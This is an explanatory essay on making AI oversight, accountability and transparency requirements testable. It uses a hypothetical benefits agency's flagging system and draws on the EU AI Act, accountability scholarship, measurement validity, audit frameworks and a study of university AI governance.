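# Turning oversight, accountability and transparency into testable requirements for AI

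## What oversight, accountability and transparency mean, and when a requirement can be tested

Laws, company policies and voluntary agreements commonly require oversight, accountability and transparency from artificial intelligence (AI) and from the organisations that build or use it. The three terms come from older writing about governments and companies, where each already had several meanings. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) note that the European Union's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) all rely on oversight or control. They add that people use these two terms interchangeably and disagree about what they mean. Both an organisation bound by such a text and the inspector who checks its compliance need to know what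 would count as a breach.

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to flag claims for suspended payment. The AI flags 1,000 claims a month, and a member of staff confirms each flag. Fifty of the flags (5%) are wrong because the claimant was entitled to the money. The only provision on supervision in the agency's policy is that the system is "subject to appropriate human oversight". Nobody could tell from this policy whether 600 wrong flags a year would be a breach, or who is responsible for dealing with them.

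### The EU AI Act

If this agency were in the European Union, it would come under the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act bans a few practices outright and attaches most of its detailed duties to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component under the EU product laws in Annex I and the product needs an outside assessment, or if its purpose is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Commission explains both routes in its draft guidelines on classification. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. They do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The lawmakers said they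 postponed the duties because technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. Both dates still held in early December 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

The agency's AI very probably belongs in the high-risk class. Annex III, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission excludes a tool that only recommends which official should assess an application, but a flag that proposes stopping someone's benefits goes well beyond that. Under a special rule for systems that public authorities use, the agency has until 2 August 2030 to comply if it puts the system into service before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly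 change the design afterwards. Until then, it will have to rely heavily on its own one-line policy.

### Accountability

Of the three terms, accountability has the most developed definition. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European institutions rather than AI, Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

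Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks the actor must also face the possibility of consequences, even if no penalty is ever imposed, because otherwise it is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without having the power to punish anyone. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency.

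This definition is deliberately narrow. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) contrasts it with accountability as a virtue, which people invoke when they praise an organisation for being open, fair and responsive. Standards for the virtue vary with the role, the country and the period, so it is very hard to measure. This sense of the word is also popular, and Bovens cites the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, who found "accountability" in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. Most of those bills hardly used the word again, let alone defined it.

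Accountability as a mechanism is easier to check, because the relationship either exists or it does not. The test is whether an ombudsman can make the benefits agency explain the 50 wrong flags, question the explanation, and bring about some consequence if it is poor. Two people who read the ombudsman's statute should give the same answer, even if they could argue indefinitely about whether the agency is "an accountable organisation".

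Whether an accountability mechanism is any good is a separate question, with no clear yes-or-no answer. Bovens évaluates it by how far it lets elected bodies steer officials, how far it curbs abuse of power, and how far it helps officials learn from mistakes. These criteria can conflict. Tight controls against corruption may curb abuse of power but leave an agency so absorbed in procedure that it learns little. A requirement for "adequate" accountability therefore has no fixed meaning until its drafter chooses a purpose.

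An organisation's own management systems cannot serve as the forum. The Office of the Auditor-General of New Zealand's *Planning for, managing, and evaluating public accountability* repeats Bovens's point that quality controls, benchmarks and satisfaction surveys are not accountability in themselves, because they involve no forum to which anyone must answer. It also describes how the World Bank responded to criticism that it was unaccountable by creating in-house evaluation groups, inspection panels and compliance posts. A 2018 study by E. Heldt concluded that these left the Bank less accountable to the outside world. One case does not prove that internal checks always reduce external accountability, but it is a reason to ask who outside an organisation can use its "accountability framework".

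### Oversight and control

Oversight usually means watching a system or an organisation and being able to step in when something goes wrong. Manheim and Homewood think this conflates two activities. They reserve "control" for operational measures that people take to prevent failures, either before or while a system runs. They use "oversight" for work done after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid future ones. A programmed limit on which claims the agency's AI may flag would be control, while a quarterly review of suspended claims or an appeal to a human reviewer would be oversight.

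Oversight and control overlap more than these definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood accept that any oversight meant to prevent harm requires control, because an alarm is no use if nobody can stop the machine. The boundary also depends on what counts as "the system". In their example, a human inspector rejects bad products at the end of an automated factory line. The inspector oversees the system if it consists only of the machinery. If the system also includes the inspector, then the inspector is a "human in the loop" and the arrangement is a form of control.

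The staff member at the benefits agency is in the same position. If the boundary encloses only the software, each confirmation counts as the policy's "human oversight", which then happens 1,000 times a month. If it encloses the whole process of suspending a claim, the confirmation is a step in that process, and there may be nobody overseeing the process. Manheim and Homewood regard the choice of boundary as a management decision with practical effects, and ask only that organisations state it clearly. A legal or policy requirement probably has to fix the boundary itself, because otherwise the agency could change whether it passes by redrawing the boundary.

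Manheim and Homewood argue that saying a system has a "human in the loop" does not demonstrate meaningful supervision, since some systems include a person only to satisfy a formal requirement. Whoever relies on a human check should name the risk it addresses and argue that the check is sufficient. Manheim and Homewood provide a form for this, which covers the method, its timing and type, the risks it reduces, the human involvement, the conditions under which it works, the ways it can fail, and the plan for reviewing it. The agency would learn a lot by filling it in. But the form has no entry for who is accountable if the check fails or what consequences they face, and Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that an organisation can meet their conditions for oversight without necessarily being accountable to anyone.

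### Transparency

Transparency means making specified information available to a specified audience in a form it can use. The audience and the use matter as much as the information. The agency could publish its AI's error rate, write to each claimant with the reason for a suspension, or open its case records to an auditor. All three are transparency, but an error rate does very little to help a claimant get the money back, and an auditor looking for a pattern needs more than one letter.

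Bovens regards transparency as a precondition for accountability, though people often treat the two as synonyms. Transparency can give forums the information they need, but it does not guarantee that any particular forum will look. In a footnote, he mentions the school inspectorates of the Netherlands and the UK, which put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet local school heads increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Bovens did not measure any effect, but the example suggests that disclosure can change the discloser's behaviour even when the intended readers make little use of it. A drafter who wants the readers to act has to plan for that separately.

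A law can specify who receives information, in what form and for what use. For example, Article 77 of the AI Act, as the European Union amended it in 2026, lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation from the authority that supervises the market, in accessible language and machine-readable format, where they need it to do their work. The article is vaguer about timing, requiring the authority to grant access "without undue delay".

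### When a requirement can be tested

A requirement is testable if two competent checkers with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. The agency's policy fails this test. One checker might find that the agency complied because a human confirmed every flag, while another might find that the oversight was not appropriate because 50 of those confirmed flags were wrong each month. Neither would be mistaken, because "appropriate" is what lawyers call a standard, as opposed to a precise rule. Drafters sometimes have good reasons to prefer a standard.

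Four elements bring a requirement of this kind closer to something that people can check and enforce:

- a named corrector, meaning a person or body with both the duty and the power to put a fault right;
- accessible evidence, which the checkers can actually obtain;
- a deadline for the correction;
- a sanction if the correction does not happen.

Two of these, evidence and a sanction, come from Bovens's definition. An actor that must explain its conduct has to provide information about it, so the definition requires evidence. The sanction is what Bovens calls "consequences", which include public criticism as well as fines.

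Bovens's definition of accountability only partly identifies who must correct a mistake. It requires an actor to explain what happened, but that person may be unable to repair anything. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A common solution is to make the person at the top answer for everyone. At the benefits agency, the director might answer to parliament for the wrong flags, while only a payments team can restore the money and only the developers can change the AI.

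*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) finds the same gap in work on AI. Kun models accountability as a chain that starts with delegating a task to the AI, continues through a request for explanation, a response, debate, judgement and a sanction, and ends with updating the AI. Discussions of accountability usually leave out the update. Other researchers had proposed seven stages of AI auditing after interviewing experts and reviewing 435 audit tools. When Kun compared these stages with the chain, none neatly matched the update. Apparently, people expect a sanction to lead to correction without assigning anyone to make it.

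The deadline does not follow from Bovens's definition of accountability, which has seven elements: a relationship between actor and forum, an obligation, explanation and justification, conduct to be explained, questions, judgement, and possible consequences. None of these sets a time limit. An agency that waited three years to give an ombudsman a full and honest account of a wrongful suspension could satisfy all seven, even though the claimant had gone without the money all that time.

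Research on oversight and administrative practice both support setting a deadline. Manheim and Homewood consider the speed of repair a critical factor when oversight works by reversing mistakes after they happen. The OECD's *Public Integrity Handbook* adopts Bovens's definition and separately advises public bodies on following up the findings of auditors and ombudsmen. They should record the date by which a response is due, set a reasonable one themselves if nobody else has, and make a named person responsible. Its example is Australia's Department of Agriculture, which assigned each recommendation from the national audit office to a specific senior person, with a deputy secretary accountable for the whole. The deadline also has to be a date or a period, because two checkers can agree on whether it has passed but may well disagree about what counts as "undue delay". For example, under a recital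 in the European Union's 2026 regulation, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, should tell national authorities within four months whether it will act on their request.

Of the four elements, evidence gives the checkers something to judge, the deadline rules out the defence that a correction is still on its way, and the name establishes whose failure it was. The sanction isn't needed for a verdict, since two checkers can agree on a breach that carries no penalty. It belongs on the list because a verdict without one may change nothing, and Kun goes further, holding that there is no accountability without a sanction. Even if the agency's policy included all four, by naming a corrector, opening its records, setting a date and attaching a penalty, the two checkers could still disagree about whether 50 wrong flags in 1,000 is a fault that anyone has to correct.

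## Breaking a broad term into criteria that can be checked

Two checkers can agree on whether 50 wrong flags in 1,000 is a breach only if the requirement specifies what to count and how much is too much. An indicator is the thing they count, something observable taken as a sign of a quality that nobody can observe directly. A threshold is the value that separates compliance from a breach. Researchers, standards bodies and auditors have published several methods for turning a word like "oversight" into indicators, but these methods mostly don't set thresholds, so whoever applies them has to choose.

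### From a loose concept to a measurement

Social scientists have spent decades measuring abstract and disputed things such as democracy and ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. It calls the abstract quality a "construct" and points out that a system meant to measure a construct actually measures something else, on the assumption that the two are linked. For example, some US courts use a tool called COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which misses crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Even if the tool predicts arrests accurately, a judge who reads the score as a forecast of crime is relying on arrests to stand in for crime.

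Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turn this approach into a procedure for evaluating generative AI. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The procedure has four steps:

1. Narrow the loose concept to an explicit definition, and choose indicators that follow from it.
2. Build the instruments that will measure those indicators, such as instructions for human raters, scoring rules or software.
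3. Apply the instruments to a sample of cases.
4. Question whether the results mean what they are supposed to mean.

The main example is measuring how far an AI's output demeans social groups. An evaluator first decides which groups to cover and what "demeaning" means, then looks in linguistics and psychology for patterns that mark such text, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs is an indicator, and the sum of these counts is the measurement. The evaluator chooses who will do the counting only after settling these points. Linguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups bring experience of such text, and paid online workers are cheaper but may need more training.

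Keeping the definition apart from the instrument lets more people take part. Someone on benefits can argue with the statement "oversight means catching wrong flags before the money stops", but would struggle to argue with a scoring script. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often jump straight from the loose concept to the instrument. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, paid workers received only a broad definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counted as one.

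The procedure does not supply a threshold. It also does not specify how much evidence is enough to trust a measurement, only that the standard should be higher when the stakes are higher.

### Construct validity

The fourth step is to check construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A testable requirement is reliable because its checkers agree, but it can still fail this check if they agree about the wrong thing. For example, a policy could require staff at the benefits agency to click "confirm" for every flag. Two checkers could agree perfectly that a member of staff clicked it 1,000 times last month, but the clicks would show almost nothing about oversight.

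Jacobs and Wallach describe a reliability failure in the UK's Universal Credit benefits system. Human Rights Watch reported that the system measured a claimant's monthly income over a period that began when they submitted their claim. Someone whose monthly pay of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month, and lose benefit as a result. The developers might have caught this by checking whether a claimant's measured income stayed the same whatever day the period began.

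Validity takes more work to establish. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which Wallach and colleagues keep:

- Face validity: the definition and the results look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers the relevant aspects of the concept, leaves out irrelevant ones, and combines them in a sensible way.
- Convergent validity: the results agree with other, already validated measures of the same thing.
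- Discriminant validity: the results do not follow some other quality too closely.
- Predictive validity: the results predict related facts that the measure does not itself include.
- Hypothesis validity: the results fit what people already know about the concept.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using the measure are acceptable.

These checks can uncover serious errors. Some US healthcare organisations chose patients for extra care with software that used expected costs to measure patients' needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. The model was therefore partly measuring access, a failure of discriminant validity that testing the accuracy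 of its cost predictions would not have revealed.

Validity is a matter of degree and depends on context, so if a law only requires a "valid" measure, two inspectors may disagree about whether an organisation has one. Someone has to weigh the evidence and decide, including when the measuring instrument is an AI. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to language models used to judge other systems' output. If the benefits agency used a language model to grade its staff's written reasons for each decision, it would need to validate those grades before relying on them.

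### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) offers a similar scheme but takes a more political view of the steps. The group brought together philosophers, engineers, social scientists and others under the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The scheme starts from a value, such as accountability. Criteria define when someone has fulfilled or violated the value, indicators show whether a criterion is met, and observables are the graded answers an assessor can give for each indicator.

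For accountability, the group suggests five criteria and 14 indicators. One indicator is whether the organisation has an ombudsperson. The best answer is that it has set one up and publicly announced it, a middling answer is that only people who meet certain requirements can contact the ombudsperson, and the worst is that none exists. Other indicators cover contracts that divide responsibility between institutions, money set aside for compensation, and whether staff can admit mistakes without excessive fear of penalties. None of the 14 covers how long the organisation takes to correct a mistake.

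The AI Ethics Impact Group argues that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, and illustrates this with a lake. Everybody wants good water quality, but people who drink from the lake want less phosphate in it than people who fish there, because phosphate feeds the food chain that the fish depend on. Measuring phosphate more precisely would not settle whose preference should prevail. Similarly, a minister worried about fraud and a claimant worried about rent might choose different indicators of "appropriate" oversight at the benefits agency. People therefore have to negotiate at every level, and the group considers choosing an indicator as much a value judgement as choosing the value.

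The group compares the resulting profile of a system to an energy efficiency label, and deliberately leaves out any verdict on what is acceptable. A separate grid sorts uses of AI into five classes by how much harm they could do and how far people depend on the decision. Regulators can then demand higher ratings for riskier uses. The group describes its tables as suggestions that need more detail before anyone can apply them directly.

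### Graded levels

Two years later, VDE developed the scheme into a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), which grades products from A (best) to G (worst) on each indicator. The project group included Siemens, SAP, BASF and the testing company TÜV Süd, as well as university researchers.

Levels can differ by audience. The specification has one indicator for explanations to the users of a system and another for explanations to the people it affects, who at the benefits agency would be the claimants. The levels for affected people are:

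| Level | How the designers prepared the explanation |
|---|---|
| A | They used feedback from the people affected |
| B | They used feedback from particular groups of affected people |
| C | They aimed it at affected people without involving them |
| D | They tailored it to only one group of affected people |
| E and F | Left blank |
| G | They did not tailor it to affected people |

Two assessors would probably agree on most of these levels, which is an improvement on "the system shall be transparent". But the levels describe how designers prepared an explanation, not whether claimants understand it. Designers can reach level A by testing the explanation with affected people or by drawing on experience from tests of earlier products, so the agency might earn an A for a letter that its present claimants cannot follow.

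The specification's levels for human oversight have a similar weakness. One indicator covers systems in which a person can intervene in every decision. To get an A, the organisation has to document how much control the person has, provide an interface that lets them easily understand and influence the decision, and record both the system's proposal and the person's decision. The agency could do all of this while its staff kept confirming 50 wrong flags a month.

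Combining grades can also obscure a low grade on one criterion. To grade a value, an assessor converts the grade for each criterion into a score and takes the rounded average. Accountability has three criteria, which are record-keeping over the system's life, liability, and human oversight. If the scores are evenly spaced, a product with an A for each of the first two and a G for oversight gets a C for accountability. No criterion can decide the grade of a value on its own, although certain indicators can decide the grade of a criterion. A buyer who wants a minimum standard of oversight should therefore set it for that criterion and ignore the overall grade.

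The buyer also has to choose the minimum level, because Hauschke and Hildebrandt set none and leave companies, users and governments to decide which level they require.

### Deriving criteria from a legal text

An auditor who has to say whether a company complies with a law needs more than a profile. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing. Its criteria are observable conditions, all of which a system must meet to comply with a given law or standard. Each must allow an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain.

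The audit has five stages. The auditor first learns what the system is and how the organisation uses it. The organisation then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms an initial opinion. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, and finally certifies whether the system passed or failed.

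Lam and colleagues worked out 14 criteria for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. Eight concern the statistical comparison of demographic groups, the only analysis the law explicitly requires. The other six cover governance and risk assessment. For example, the company must have a party accountable for the risk of bias and show that this party has carried out its duties. One of the more detailed conditions is that this party must have influence over changes to the product.

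The auditors added those six criteria themselves. Lam and colleagues reasonably argue that nobody can trust the statistics without knowing how the company produced them. But deriving criteria from a law then takes judgement as well as close reading, and another auditor could derive a different set. Some of the wording is also still vague. The last of the 14 criteria requires the risk assessment to demonstrate "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", and "appropriate" is the word that made the benefits agency's policy untestable. The method depends on auditors being trained to make such judgements consistently, and Lam and colleagues acknowledge that little such training exists.

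Faults in the legal text also carry over into a criterion audit. If the law is too broad, the audit may change little, and if it is too narrow, auditors may check every listed item but miss the law's purpose. All the authors work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, and they mention both their practical experience with the method and their interest in its wider use.

### Checklists and mappings

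*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) is the most comprehensive attempt to break the Act into criteria that can be checked. It sorts the duties for high-risk systems under 11 headings, divides these into 48 smaller requirements, and matches them with 66 activities that an assessor could carry out. The activities come from international standards, an auditing manual, data protection law and research papers. Under human oversight, for example, an assessor confirms that a person can take control of the system at any time and that tamper-evident logs record what it does.

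A mapping like this can save an organisation a lot of time, and it makes omissions easier to see. But it is one interpretation of the Act, and Buscemi and colleagues expect others to divide the duties differently. It also rarely specifies what result would be good enough. For example, an assessor has to check whether a system's confidence scores are "appropriately aligned" with its performance, but the mapping does not define how close the two should be.

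It can be hard to decide which requirement a problem falls under. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes training sessions in which people use a checklist to find ethical problems in a project, match each problem to one of seven standard requirements, and choose measures from a prepared list. In early sessions, participants had trouble with the matching. For instance, a worry about automated reporting in healthcare might belong under human oversight or technical robustness. If two inspectors put the same problem under different requirements, they may apply different criteria and reach different verdicts.

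Critics of checklists worry that people will think completing one guarantees compliance. Prégent and Grinbaum respond by making their checklist deliberately incomplete and having groups argue over it. This trains judgement well, but an inspector could hardly base a fine on an incomplete list.

### Document checks and behaviour checks

The items on such lists need one of two kinds of check. A document check establishes that something exists on paper, such as a policy, log, contract or job description, while a behaviour check establishes what the system or the people around it do. For example, a document check can show whether an agency has a written procedure for reviewing flags, but it takes a behaviour check to show whether reviewers reject most wrong flags.

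Buscemi and colleagues divide their 66 activities into 53 controls, which examine processes and safeguards, and 13 tests, which empirically examine a system's behaviour or properties. All seven activities under human oversight and all five under accountability are controls. The tests cover areas such as robustness, bias and energy use.

The mapping's labels do not quite match the distinction between documents and behaviour. A manual override is labelled a control in the mapping, but an assessor could check it by pressing the button. Conversely, some of the 13 tests only require an assessor to find out whether somebody else has done the testing. For example, an assessor could read a report to check whether the organisation has experts attack the system to find its weaknesses.

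The mapping's case study shows how little a control can require. It concerns software that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. One activity under accountability is to check whether users can report problems or contest the AI's decisions. The case study's entry for this activity is that people can flag errors "through internal validation interfaces". That may be sensible for software still in development, but a benefits agency could offer the same kind of evidence while giving claimants no way to complain.

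Document checks are still worth having because they are cheap, two checkers will usually agree on the result, and many behaviour checks depend on them. For example, nobody can work out how often staff reject wrong flags if the agency keeps no record of their decisions. Relying on document checks alone is risky, though. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that requirements covering only an organisation's processes invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

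A drafter can sort the items by asking whether the agency could pass each one in a month when its staff confirmed all 50 wrong flags. It could pass "staff are able to override the AI", "the agency logs every decision" and "the agency has defined who is responsible". The list should include at least one item the agency would fail.

### How the methods compare

None of these works puts a price on its method, so the costs in this table are rough judgements from the work involved.

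| Method | Input | Output | Who decides the threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement approach (Jacobs and Wallach; Wallach and colleagues) | A loose or disputed concept | A definition, indicators, an instrument, and evidence of validity | Whoever uses the measurements | High: trained raters, trial runs, validity checks |
| Values, criteria, indicators and observables (AI Ethics Impact Group) | A value | Criteria and indicators with graded answers | Regulators or users | Medium: negotiation at every level |
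| Graded levels (Hauschke and Hildebrandt) | A product and a fixed set of indicators | Grades from A to G | Companies, users or governments | Low to medium once the indicators exist |
| Criterion audit (Lam and colleagues) | A law or standard | Public criteria, a report, and a pass or fail | The law or official guidelines where they set one, otherwise the auditor | Medium to high: outside experts, interviews, verification |
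| Mapping (Buscemi and colleagues) | The EU AI Act | 66 activities for an assessor | Mostly the assessor | Low for document checks, higher for tests |
| Training checklist (Prégent and Grinbaum) | A project or system | Problems and a prioritised list of measures | The participants | Low: sessions of about three hours |

The methods can be used together. A mapping quickly shows what an organisation has overlooked, and a criterion audit is useful once a law has fixed the main terms. The measurement approach is probably best for a single phrase that is vague but very important, because the drafter must define the phrase before measuring anything.

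### The benefits agency's policy, step by step

Under the agency's policy, the system is "subject to appropriate human oversight". The drafter first has to choose what oversight is for, and decides that it should stop wrong flags before claimants lose money. One alternative is to ensure that a person takes part in every decision, but the drafter rejects it because the agency already does this and it has not helped anyone.

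The drafter then has to decide what the system includes, and limits it to the software so that the requirement applies to the staff who confirm flags. If the system included the whole process, the requirement would apply to the managers who review suspensions afterwards. The agency needs their review as well, but the managers would usually find a mistake only after the payment had stopped.

The drafter then chooses an indicator, the share of wrong flags that staff reject, which is now 0 out of 50. Staff could score 100% by rejecting every flag, so the drafter adds a second indicator, the share of correct flags that they reject. The drafter doesn't use the more obvious indicator, the share of suspensions that are wrong (now 5%), because it has poor discriminant validity. It depends on the quality of the AI as well as on the staff. If the developers halved the AI's errors, it would fall to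 2.5% even if the staff still caught none of them.

Both indicators depend on knowing which flags are wrong. Counting successful appeals would be easy, but many claimants may never appeal, and an agency that made appeals harder would appear to improve. The drafter therefore requires experienced caseworkers to re-examine a random sample of flags without seeing the first decision. They count a flag as wrong if the claimant was entitled to the money, even if the file did not show it. Counting only the errors visible in the file would be more lenient on staff, but the agency could then score well by never asking claimants for missing information.

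The sample has to come from all flags, because a sample of suspended claims would leave out every flag that staff had rightly rejected. Its size is a compromise between precision and workload. A sample of 200 flags a quarter would contain only about 10 wrong ones, so a single decision would move the result by 10 percentage points. A sample of 600 would contain about 30, but even if staff caught 24 of them (80%), their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The drafter could require statistical confidence that the true rate is above the threshold, but this would take a much larger sample. The requirement instead compares the sample result directly with the threshold, which at least gives every checker the same answer. Two caseworkers each examining the 600 flags would add 1,200 reviews a quarter to the 3,000 that staff already do.

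No amount of measurement will produce the threshold. The drafter might base it on past performance, but staff now catch no wrong flags, so that would approve the present arrangement. The drafter asks instead how many wrongful suspensions are tolerable. This is a value judgement, and ideally the minister responsible would make it after hearing from claimants. Suppose the answer is 10 a month. With 50 wrong flags a month, staff would have to catch 80% of them. The limit on rejecting correct flags is a similar judgement about how much money the agency can afford to pay out wrongly, and here it is 5%. The vague sentence becomes:

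> Each quarter, two experienced caseworkers independently re-examine 600 flags, drawn at random from all flags, without seeing the first decision. A third caseworker settles any disagreement. Staff must have rejected at least 80% of the flags that these caseworkers judge wrong, and no more than 5% of those they judge correct.

The last step is to check whether the clause measures what it should. If it does, successful appeals per flag should fall in quarters when staff catch more wrong flags. If they don't fall, the caseworkers may be making the same mistakes as the staff. The agency should also watch for side effects, such as long delays while staff check each flag, or staff putting the target ahead of everything else.

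The clause also tests only the staff's oversight, so the agency would need a separate limit on the AI's errors. If the AI got worse and produced 100 wrong flags a month, staff could catch 80 of them and still pass, but 20 claimants would wrongly lose their money.

The agency would fail on current figures because its staff reject none of the wrong flags. Two checkers should easily agree on that, but the clause does not yet make anyone responsible for fixing the problem.

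## Naming who must correct a fault and who can demand it

Suppose the benefits agency adds a sentence to its policy: "The Head of Claims Review is responsible for the AI." This is better than naming nobody. Under the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's principles for the US state's use of AI, "mechanisms should be maintained to modify, supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that do not work as intended. That leaves open who should maintain these mechanisms and who should use them.

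But naming a job title isn't enough. The Head may need the finance director's agreement to restore a payment, or may have no rule for deciding which flags are wrong. Whoever must correct a fault also needs the power to do it, and the agency's new sentence gives the Head only the duty. A recent study of universities found this lack of power far more often than a failure to name someone.

### A stress test of five universities

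*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) examined whether the published rules of five universities in Western Australia would lead to an accountable decision in 15 situations involving AI. The method adapts policy stress-testing, in which planners ask how a policy would hold up in several possible futures. Planners usually do this in workshop discussions, which are hard for others to repeat or check. Poudyal instead fixed the documents, situations and scoring rules on 20 July 2026, before judging any case.

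Poudyal read 133 documents, between 17 and 38 from each university. Besides AI policies, they covered subjects such as assessment, privacy, research ethics, student appeals, procurement and the delegation of powers. Poudyal read each university's documents together because a single problem can fall under several of them. A privacy policy, an appeals policy and a security standard may each look adequate even if none of them establishes who is in charge of a university-wide AI system.

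The 15 situations fall into five groups: assessment, identity and representation, group work, research, and AI that stays with a student over time. Each group has three levels of autonomy:

- Augmentation: a person keeps real control, for example by using AI to help draft an assignment.
- Delegation: a person hands over a limited task and reviews the output, for example by having AI produce the assignment.
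- Autonomous substitution: the AI acts with standing authority and little review, for example by completing a student's assessments for a whole semester.

In the identity group, the AI first privately helps a student with a lecture, then attends class in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal.

Applying 15 situations to five universities gave 75 cases. Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six dimensions.

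| Dimension | What a case needed for the top score |
|---|---|
| Scope recognition | The documents explicitly recognise the situation |
| Authority allocation | A named authority has criteria, a process and a route of review |
| Normative coherence | The rules explicitly agree with one another |
| Procedural actionability | An affected person can follow a complete series of steps, with requirements and timing |
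| Safeguard coverage | There are specific safeguards, oversight and a remedy |
| Adaptive capacity | Somebody is in charge of reviewing the rules, both regularly and after certain events |

Poudyal did not add up or average the scores. Consistent university rules do not help a student if nobody has the authority to decide the case. An average could hide that gap, as it can in the VDE specification's grades.

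A case counted as "resolved" if the documents prescribed the answer and scored the maximum for scope, authority, procedure and safeguards and at least 2 for coherence. It counted as "resolved through structured discretion" if the documents left the answer to someone's judgement, scored at least 2 for both authority and procedure, and provided a review or appeal.

A case was "indeterminate" if the documents did not recognise the situation, gave no usable procedure, left out a critical safeguard, or scored 0 or 1 for authority. A score of 1 meant that they named a role only in general terms. Cases that had none of these failures but still fell short of a complete route were also indeterminate, and Poudyal called them near misses.

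Of the 75 cases, 6 were resolved, 14 were resolved through structured discretion, and 55 (73%) were indeterminate. The results got much worse as the AI became more autonomous.

| Level of autonomy | Resolved | Structured discretion | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Delegation | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Autonomous substitution | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The universities therefore had a complete route for 16 of 25 cases at the lowest level, 4 at the middle level and none at the highest. All four at the middle level concerned assessment, where universities already had roles and processes for judging students' work. All 15 identity cases were indeterminate, including private help with a lecture. All five universities had a route when an AI's memory was limited to one course, but none had one when the AI built a profile of a student across several courses.

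The main problem Poudyal found was authority, on which 50 cases scored too low. The other five indeterminate cases were near misses, so every case with an outright failure had an authority gap. In all 50, the documents named a role but lacked enough detail on how the person in that role should decide, or on what an affected person could do next. Authority was the only outright failure in 30 of the 50. Poudyal found no direct contradictions between documents.

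Poudyal concludes that naming another office, committee or dean would not fix the main weakness. A workable allocation needs a role with real authority, criteria for the decision, a procedure people can access, and a way to have the decision reviewed. The agency's sentence about the Head of Claims Review has none of these and would probably score 1.

These figures depend heavily on one person's judgement. Poudyal wrote the situations, scored every case and audited the scores, with no second coder. The line between a score of 1 and 2 for authority largely determines the headline result, and another reader might well draw it elsewhere. Fixing the rules in advance made it harder to adjust them to suit the results, but it does not show that two people would apply them the same way.

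The study also covers only public documents. Some universities may have good internal procedures, and a sensible dean may regularly settle such cases without written criteria. But a student with a grievance often has only the public documents to go on. A sample of five universities in one state also cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere. Poudyal describes the most autonomous situations as stress tests, not forecasts.

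### Structured discretion

In 14 of the 20 cases with a complete route, the documents used structured discretion rather than prescribing an answer. Under structured discretion, a named authority decides each case using stated criteria and a set procedure, and there is a route of appeal. An instruction to "consult your lecturer" does not qualify if the documents omit how the lecturer should decide and what happens afterwards. Poudyal argues that such an instruction looks flexible but passes the uncertainty on to students and frontline staff.

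Structured discretion helps make requirements testable because checkers only have to agree that the right person made the decision, considered the criteria, followed the procedure and allowed an appeal, not that the decision was the best one. They can establish most of these points from the file.

This suits faults whose remedy depends on the circumstances. If staff at the benefits agency caught 78% of wrong flags, just below the 80% threshold, extra training might be enough. If they caught none, as is the case now, the Head should probably stop the AI while the agency reorganises its checks. A drafter could try to write a rule for every result, but would almost certainly miss some.

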